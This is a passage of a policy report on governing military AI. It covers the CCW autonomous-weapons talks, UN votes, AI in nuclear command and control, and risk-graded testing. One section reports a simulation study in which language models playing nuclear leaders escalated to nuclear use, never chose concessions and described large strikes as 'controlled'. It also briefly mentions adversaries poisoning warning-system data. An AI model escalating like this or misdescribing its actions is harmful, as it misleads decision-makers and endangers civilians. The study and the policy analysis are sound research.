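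The argument that the law implicitly requires human control is based on the fact that its duties fall on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine has no legal duties, and a commander cannot perform these duties without being able to foresee roughly what a weapon will hit. On this view, the law must therefore require enough human control for commanders to perform them.

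The opposing argument is that none of these rules mentions control over a weapon, and the law has long allowed weapons that nobody controls when they strike. An anti-vehicle mine explodes under anything heavy enough, perhaps months after the soldier who laid it has left. States regulated such mines in another protocol of the CCW without concluding that all of them were illegal.

The argument for an implicit requirement seems strong for the stages before launch. An army that released the radar munition without knowing what else transmits in the area could hardly claim to have taken precautions. The argument is weaker for supervision and the ability to stop an attack. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but an army that isn't watching won't find this out, and a gunner cannot call back an artillery shell. Supporters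 of the ICRC's position can answer that a shell is in the air for a minute and a loitering munition for hours, so much more can change. That difference is a good reason to write a new rule on supervision, but perhaps weaker evidence that one already exists.

The dispute has affected even the layout of the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in the December 2025 version, the chair moved human judgment and control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This removed a placement that had favoured Austria's side but did not settle the dispute.

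### China's acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In April 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper for the GGE that year described "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" as too general, and defined autonomous lethal weapons by five characteristics. In a 2022 working paper China called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable".

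| Characteristic | Meaning in the Chinese papers | Radar munition without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, and the means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable, since a person sets the limits and launches it |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target | No, it attacks only listed signals |
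| Evolution | It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

An "acceptable" weapon, by contrast, may be highly autonomous but is always under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Critics object that almost no weapon would fall into the first category. The papers present the five characteristics as basic features of one class of weapon, so the most natural reading is that a weapon must have all five. Humanitarian law already forbids any weapon with the fourth characteristic. Armies would not want such a weapon either, because it would kill their own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. A ban on these terms would not require China to give up any of the Harpy loitering munitions it bought from Israel in the 1990s.

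A defender of the Chinese position could point to the second category, acceptable weapons, which has a much stricter test. The munition without a link fails that test because nobody can suspend the attack, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. China's position would be one of the strictest of any major military power if it forbade everything that fails the second test, but one of the weakest if it forbade only weapons with all five characteristics.

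The other possible defence is that narrow bans are easier to agree on. Most major powers have accepted the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. But that protocol affected a real product, since a Chinese company was already marketing such a laser at the time, whereas no known weapon has all five characteristics that China's proposed ban requires. The criticism of the proposed ban is therefore right, and China could answer most of it by stating what should happen to the weapons in the gap.

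### Prohibitions and restrictions

China's split is one version of the two-tier model, which has growing support in the GGE. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that armed forces cannot use without violating humanitarian law. The second would allow all others, within limits. Most of the disagreement is about which weapons belong in which tier.

The drafts have worded the first tier in several ways. A November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment, making control itself the test. The 18 December version of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) would have barred states from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. States could have kept a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them once they were no longer needed. The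 draft report of July 2026 also prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) welcomed that paragraph as a practical expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

Prohibiting what is already illegal could still be useful for two reasons. The rules of war mostly govern the use of weapons, while the December draft would have also covered their production and stockpiling. A written test would also give lawyers a standard to apply before a weapon kills any civilians. Neither benefit would matter if each government decided by itself whether its weapons passed.

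For this reason, some participants want prohibitions that do not depend on such a judgment. The ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are inherently military objects such as tanks, and not civilian objects that an army is using, such as a bridge. The radar munition would satisfy both rules, although it would probably kill the radar's crew. A drone that searches a street for people carrying rifles would violate the first, however accurate it was. The ban on targeting humans would stop armies from using a machine to decide that someone is a soldier. This is probably the most dangerous decision to delegate, because a farmer may also carry a rifle and a soldier may be trying to surrender.

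### The text of September 2026

Under its 2023 mandate, the GGE had to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, and the mandate left open whether that instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked through the chair's successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

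The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The report contains the first description of these weapons that all the parties have accepted. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

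Before the paragraph's adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of it. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not what it was built for. The group also distinguished between a specific set of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. The radar munition may fall outside the description if the staff send it against a particular battery they have found, but it falls inside if they send it to find any radar of a certain type.

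Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts the weapon needs to work. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a radar, a second may confirm it, and software far away may pass its position to whichever munition is nearest. Under the new wording, each of these might count as part of the weapon simply because it can contribute. The chair believed the change did not alter the meaning. If Sari is right, the description covers more equipment than governments realised, including some they may have to submit to legal review.

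Other late changes weakened the text. The table sets earlier language from 2026 beside what happened to it in September.

| Subject | Earlier 2026 drafts | September |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Behaviour of the weapon | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | "Predictable" and "reliable" reportedly deleted |
| Targets chosen by AI | Human review before a strike | Reportedly deleted |
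| Ethics | A factor to consider in using AI weapons | Reportedly deleted |
| Components | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |

The accounts of the deletions all go back to the Washington Post, which cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. It reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed for the deletions on the last day, in a closed meeting with the cameras off. Each side had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, says the revisions came in the final 15 hours, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) says the two countries forced the removals. Austria's delegate gave some support to this account a week later, at the preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting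 Parties*. According to the machine transcript, the delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute.

Human review of targets is the most serious loss. Without it, a state could comply by exercising control only at the earlier stages, which is roughly how the United States already interprets its own directive. Predictability also matters, because a commander can set useful limits only for a weapon whose behaviour is foreseeable. The report still partly addresses predictability because, according to the chair's summary, it requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

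Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns, since a government might otherwise claim that software supplies the control and a person only the judgment. According to a UN transcript, Greece accepted the new word order because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch also asked states to keep two practical measures from the draft: an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The second is close to the "human suspension at any time" that China once proposed for all weapons using AI.

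Several governments joined the consensus but interpreted it narrowly. Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase. It also argued that a weapon may act by itself within parameters a human has authorised. Russia's delegate said at the preparatory meeting that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves.

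All 128 parties have accepted the words, but they have not agreed on what a person must do. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated the progress in the talks but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria drew the same conclusion and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining issues. China welcomed the report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether this should be a treaty.

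### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties took up the report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

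Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the parties worked informally all week without adopting an agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave this account to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

Løvold recorded how supporters of a treaty then gave up its binding character in steps. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. It became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements". In the end, the text no longer addressed legal force. Russia was still not satisfied, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to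 accept negotiations of any kind.

The surviving text directs the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, the experts will first draft the provisions and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms throughout.

Opinions of the result differ. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded to the Associated Press that it could be seen positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold believes that states serious about such rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

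The new mandate is a modest advance on the 2023 one, because the experts now have to write the instrument rather than formulate elements of it. But they will start from a text that has just lost several safeguards, and either Russia or the United States can prevent the instrument from becoming binding in 2028. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and armies will keep buying and improving the weapons in the meantime.

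Rauf thinks a separate treaty process, like the one that banned cluster munitions, depends on whether the next two years bring results and whether the majority is willing to change forum. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's prohibitions in full. It would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons, but it might make it harder for them to sell such weapons or use them alongside allies that had signed.

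### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules have won large majorities in the General Assembly that they could not use in the CCW. Austria and a varied group of co-sponsors have proposed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Assembly adopted the first by 152 votes to 4, the second by 166 to 3 and the third by 164 to 6. The United States first voted no on the third, in December 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported the next one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

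The resolutions have created opportunities for discussion, but none contains a rule on human control that armed forces must follow. The first led to a report by the Secretary-General. After the second, resolution 79/62, 96 states took part in two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Bruun and colleagues note that many of them welcomed the chance to discuss subjects that receive little attention in Geneva, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. In the third, resolution 80/57, the Assembly urged the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's elements with a view to future negotiations.

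A state can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. At the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), far below 163. JURIST describes those 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since more than 60 UN members are outside the CCW, but they suggest that some governments are willing to call for progress in New York without yet committing to binding limits.

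## Nuclear decisions and strategic stability

The principle of human control seems almost settled for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said publicly that people will decide whether to use them, and no government openly argues for leaving that decision to a computer. But AI could make nuclear war more likely even if a human gives every launch order, because it can mislead that person or make waiting seem too dangerous.

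### How AI could weaken deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A government has little reason to strike first if it expects enough of its enemy's weapons to survive and hit back. Both sides therefore need weapons that can survive an attack and a reliable system for detecting attacks and sending orders. This system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), includes early-warning satellites and radars, the staff and software that interpret their data, and the links to missile crews.

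US nuclear forces already use AI for analysis. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes their commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret "vast data streams". Several of the dangers arise at this stage, well before anyone considers a launch.

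The most familiar risk is a false warning. In 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

AI might sort such signals better than the Soviet software did, but real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate program would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a program examines 10,000 flashes, fires and rocket launches a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack, producing 3.65 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year, and the program is certain to detect it, only about one alarm in 3,650 would be real.

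The usual safeguard against false alarms is a second sensor. If a radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand, a confirmed false alarm occurs about once in 274 years, and a confirmed alarm has roughly a one-in-five chance of being real. But this works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If a single AI model interprets both sensors' data, or if two models learned from the same simulated attacks, the same error can affect both readings and look like independent confirmation.

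Engineers may have to rely on simulations to develop AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that there is little training data for NC3, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. An enemy could also tamper with the data, for instance to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

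A human launch decision prevents a false alarm from setting off missiles directly and gives someone like Petrov a chance to doubt it, but it doesn't improve the warning. An officer who sees only a confidence score of 99% has less to reason with than one who can see that the system is reporting five missiles. RSIS also warns that people under pressure may rely too much on a recommendation that looks objective.

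AI could also change how much time leaders have to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. If software reduces the analysis from five minutes to one, the president gains four minutes to think. This is a good argument for using AI in early warning, but only if the armed forces leave those minutes to the president. A rule that a human must decide doesn't set a minimum time for deciding, and Kimball worries that the armed forces will use the speed to operate faster, leaving people too little time to check the decisions or the plans behind them.

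Better tracking of nuclear missiles could threaten deterrence even if every system works perfectly. Countries hide some of these missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all. AI could search satellite images for the trucks, learn their routes, and help pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea.

Suppose a country has 60 missile trucks and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, six trucks survive on average, and the enemy's chance of destroying all of them is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. At 99% per truck, that chance rises to about 55%. Tracking therefore has to be almost perfect before a first strike could look safe, and even then the attacker would be taking an enormous risk. The defender can also use decoys, and software can't find a submarine whose sound never reaches a sensor.

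However, the defender doesn't know how well its enemy can track the missile trucks. A government that fears losing them may plan to launch on warning, let local commanders fire without further orders, or build more missiles. Building more is now easier for Russia and the United States, because New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in 2026. Requiring a human to make the launch decision does almost nothing to solve this problem, since a person who fears losing the weapons also has a reason to launch early.

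The last danger is that conventional fighting could escalate to nuclear use. If two navies have autonomous drones in the same strait, one drone might misread a turn as an attack and fire. The other side's drones could fire back within seconds, and soon both sides could be striking radars and communications centres ashore. If one of those centres also serves nuclear forces, its owner may think the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. Kimball notes that in 2024 the then commander of US nuclear forces praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Such integration may be efficient, but it makes this misunderstanding more likely. Human control over the drones could stop the escalation early, while a rule about nuclear launches applies only at the end.

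### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can safely test these dangers in a real crisis, so researchers use simulations. Studies from 2024 found that language models tended to escalate conflicts, and one found the models more aggressive than human experts in the same scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer and more complicated test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers.

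Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline in the scenario. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numerical ranking.

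Payne also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told the move was unintended.

Counting both sides of the games against itself, each model played 14 times. The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers of appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
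|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

In the two accidents, the program raised GPT-5.2's choices to all-out war. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but some of Payne's own footnotes list the escalations as its choices, which makes the accidents easy to misread. The expanded campaign was already extreme, since the model was using nuclear weapons on a large scale while describing its strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets".

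No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Time pressure made GPT-5.2 far more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in one of its six open-ended simulations and in all eight with a deadline. Rival models had come to predict restraint from it, and those predictions were badly wrong. Payne concludes that developers should test models with and without deadlines, because a model that seems cautious in one setting may be dangerous in another. This is also sensible advice for any army that wants to use a model to help commanders in a crisis.

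The experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the story. For example, a model might escalate because its government is about to fall, not because time is short. The sample is also so small that one appearance more or less changes a model's rate by seven percentage points. No humans played under the same rules, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. The stakes also differ, because a real leader may save a city by conceding, and the models had only a game to lose.

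Newer models may behave differently, and armies are more likely to use them as advisers than as commanders. Requiring a human to make the launch decision would prevent a model from firing weapons itself. But if the model never suggests a concession, a tired president may not think of one.

### Promises of human control from 2022 to 2026

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and analysis as well as the launch. But the three governments did not define "critical" or say how much involvement is enough, so an officer who watches an AI system sort radar signals could count as involved.

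The United States put almost the same wording into its February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration on military AI but removed it from the final version published that November. One plausible reason is that it was seeking support from dozens of governments without nuclear weapons, whose promises on the subject would have changed little. American officials then sought the promise from the other nuclear powers. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

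China made a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint, reportedly because of its nuclear language. The shorter November wording covers only the decision, not the analysis behind it, which may have made it easier for China to accept. It would rule out a computer launching missiles on its own, but it does not limit the use of AI in early warning.

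In December 2024 the US Congress included in its annual defence act a related policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This gives the American position a legal basis that a diplomatic statement lacks, but because the provision is a statement of policy, it has no obvious means of enforcement.

The three-country promise remained in place after the US administration changed in 2025. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on 31 October on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, repeated the 2022 formula and called it a "long-standing commitment". The closest thing to a reaffirmation between the United States and China is the understanding on major military operations that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. It would cover a nuclear strike, but Bessent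 did not mention nuclear weapons when describing it.

Russia has not joined either formula. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system reportedly designed to send launch orders if a nuclear attack cut off the country's leaders, although in most accounts officers take the final step. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify that a machine would order the strike, and "automatic" could mean that commanders have their orders in advance.

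Such arrangements can appeal to a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automating nuclear threats may also make them more credible, because it reduces human control. If so, a weaker nuclear power may be reluctant to give up that advantage by promising human control without getting something in return.

Other governments would also find these promises even harder to check than limits on other military software, because NC3 systems are among a state's most secret.

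### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common standard. It began consultations in July 2025 and proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI in NC3 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United Nations lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Kazakhstan and Kiribati both suffered nuclear tests on their territory.

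In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that, until all nuclear weapons are gone, states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those with AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply those policies. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the following year's agenda.

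This goes further than the statement by Biden and Xi, because human control must cover the systems as well as the final decision. But the resolution does not define human control or oversight, and it is only a recommendation despite the word "demands". When introducing the resolution, Mexico stressed that it would create no new process and cost the UN nothing, according to the machine-generated transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

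The First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Promise of human control noted in the resolution | Vote on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Against |
| Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Against |
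| China | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | None | Against |
| India and Pakistan | None | Abstained |
| Israel and North Korea | None | Against |

The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They had a point, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, and leaves out the possibility that better analysis could prevent a false alarm. Japan and Switzerland, which have no nuclear weapons, shared part of this concern. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, according to the machine-generated transcript of the United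 Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour, but thought the text could have included more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

Still, the lack of a paragraph on benefits seems a weak reason to vote against a principle the three governments reaffirmed in the same speech. They could have abstained, as Japan and China did. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The request to publish policies and explain how they work would be a new expectation, and the demand for control over whole systems might restrict the analysis that the US nuclear command now considers essential.

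Russia objected on procedural grounds that the subject was premature for the General Assembly because the nuclear-weapon states had not first discussed it among themselves. This argument would be more convincing if such talks were under way, and they would leave out the countries that would suffer from a nuclear war without having any say in it. China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and disclose information about them.

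Some supporters were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear powers to "turn their back". Zimbabwe (2025) said that its vote for human control was not a licence to use nuclear weapons. Countries that want to abolish these weapons face a difficulty, because a rule about who may launch them can seem to accept that they may be launched.

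In the votes on individual paragraphs, states also disagreed about the technology. In the Assembly, 47 states abstained on a paragraph warning that malfunctions, intrusions and AI "hallucinations" could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows. Switzerland, which had abstained on it in committee, thought the paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The second criticism is fair if a human must approve every launch, though an AI error could still cause an incident indirectly by misleading that person.

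Eight states voted against putting AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on the UN General Assembly's 2026 agenda, but the item was included. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Assembly has since voted on a successor to its 2025 resolution. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes that resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

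On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

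## Agile governance through graded rules, testing and legal review

Rules for military AI have to cover software that may change every month, in uses that range from ordering spare parts to choosing targets, so they need revising more often than a promise that people will decide on nuclear launches, which can stay the same for decades. China proposes agile governance, which means grading systems by risk, regulating the dangerous ones more strictly, and revising the rules as the technology changes, without holding back innovation. China has not specified the grades in any of its published papers.

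### From software development to the armed forces

The term "agile governance" comes from "agile" software development, in which programmers release an early version of a product and improve it in short cycles. The World Economic Forum applied the idea to government in 2018. Elmi and Davis (2018), in *How governance is changing in the 4IR*, announced a Forum initiative to speed up policymakers' response to new technology. The Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" that is no longer the work of governments alone.

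In *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?*, Broekaert and Espinel (2018) described agile governance as a process in which governments would set goals instead of checklists, test rules in pilot schemes, and change any that missed their goals. They cited Rwanda's drone regulation, which considers a drone's mission as well as its physical specifications. They also approved of "best practices in lieu of regulation", such as an American cybersecurity framework that companies can adapt to their own needs. Espinel ran a software industry association, which had an obvious interest in this lighter option. By 2021 seven governments, including those of Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, had formed the Agile Nations network, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty* (2021).

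In June 2019, a Chinese national expert committee made agile governance the last of its eight principles for AI. The committee asks AI developers to resolve risks while promoting innovation, and to keep improving how they manage a product throughout its life, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). The committee may have taken the term from the Forum, but it cites no source. Its principles do not mention armed forces or grades of risk.

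China's 2021 position paper included graded rules but did not use the term "agile governance". China combined the two for AI in general in 2023 and for military AI in Seoul in September 2024, the earliest known military use of the term. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, repeated the principle at the UN, in the same clause as prudence.

The military version of agile governance lost an important part of the original idea. The Forum wanted companies and citizens to help write the rules and to tell governments when the rules failed. Armies test their weapons in secret, and people harmed by mistake can't easily complain to whoever approved the weapon, so an army needs other ways to find out that a rule isn't working.

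### An illustrative grading of three systems

China comes closest to setting criteria in its working paper on autonomous weapons. China (2022) wanted regulation to depend on the scenario and the degree of autonomy. It also asked the Geneva experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. But it left the specific measures to each country.

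The grading below is therefore an illustration, not Chinese policy. It is based on how bad a mistake could be and whether somebody could catch it in time.

| | Maintenance prediction | Target recommendation | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative class | Low | High | Very high |
| A serious mistake | A worn engine stays in service | An analyst accepts a family home as a command post | It dives at an ambulance |
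| Who could catch it | A mechanic, before the flight | The analyst, given enough time | Perhaps nobody after launch |
| Duties before use | Tests on old engine records | Tests with analysts as well as software, and a legal review | Live trials, a legal review, and limits on area and time |
| Monitoring | Compare predictions with what mechanics find | Check a random sample, and log the time spent on each decision | Investigate every strike |
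| Change that requires a new grading or new tests | The program clears aircraft to fly by itself | It starts to recommend people as well as buildings | A new target library, or a move from open sea to a city |

This order depends on human checks as well as the severity of the harm. A failed engine can kill a whole crew, but the maintenance program is in the lowest class because a mechanic can inspect the engine first. If the air force dismissed its mechanics and relied on the program, the program would belong in a higher class, even with the same code.

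Workload matters in a similar way for target recommendation. An analyst who receives 20 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each. At 200 recommendations, the analyst has less than two and a half minutes for each and is a much weaker safeguard. An army that graded the software only at purchase would miss this change.

The classes of military AI that most need monitoring are also the hardest to monitor. When a program predicts an engine fault, a mechanic who opens the engine soon learns whether the prediction was right. After an air strike, the army may never find out who was in the building, so it can't calculate the targeting program's real error rate.

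Programme managers also have an incentive to argue for a low class because it saves them time and money. One safeguard would be to let any unit raise a system's class immediately but to require an office outside the programme to approve any reduction.

### Testing before use and after each update

TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing means running the system and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough for the mission. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification suits the real task. A program that reliably recognises tanks in summer photographs could pass verification but fail validation if the army expects to fight in snow.

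Showing that a serious mistake is rare takes many tests. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that its target-recommendation system marks a civilian vehicle as military less than once in 1,000 cases. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 0.999^*n* of making no mistakes in *n* trials, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. The army needs about 3,000 error-free trials, and the result holds only if the trial cases resemble those the system will meet in war.

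The software alone could process 3,000 labelled images very quickly, but the army also needs to know how analysts perform with it, because they may correct its mistakes or accept them. At five minutes an image, ten analysts dividing the set between them would need 25 hours each. Running the trial for each of 12 combinations of sensor, terrain and season would take each analyst 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks.

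Trials on this scale would still be under way when the Department of War's 30-day deadline for new commercial models ran out. Under earlier practice, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Much of that delay probably came from security requirements rather than accuracy tests, so shortening it is not necessarily reckless. But soldiers who used to get outdated models may now get models that nobody has tested for their particular job.

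The January 2026 memorandum resembles agile software development. It calls for operators' feedback "within days not years" and for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". It also requires contractors to build systems with parts that the armed forces can replace at commercial speed. A drone's target-recognition software could then change several times a year while its airframe and name stayed the same.

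An update can reduce a program's total mistakes and still make it more dangerous. For example, the old version might make 30 mistakes in 3,000 cases and the new one 20, but 15 of those 20 might be missed ambulances that the old version recognised. An army that compared only the totals would install the update. It could instead keep a permanent set of important cases, run every new version on them, and repeat the slower trials with analysts whenever the results change in a way that matters.

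REAIM's Pathways to Action recommends limiting each system to the uses for which it has passed tests, and updating risk assessments as systems, surroundings and threats change. It also warns that rapid advances in AI "may outpace assurance methods".

### Incident reports and imported systems

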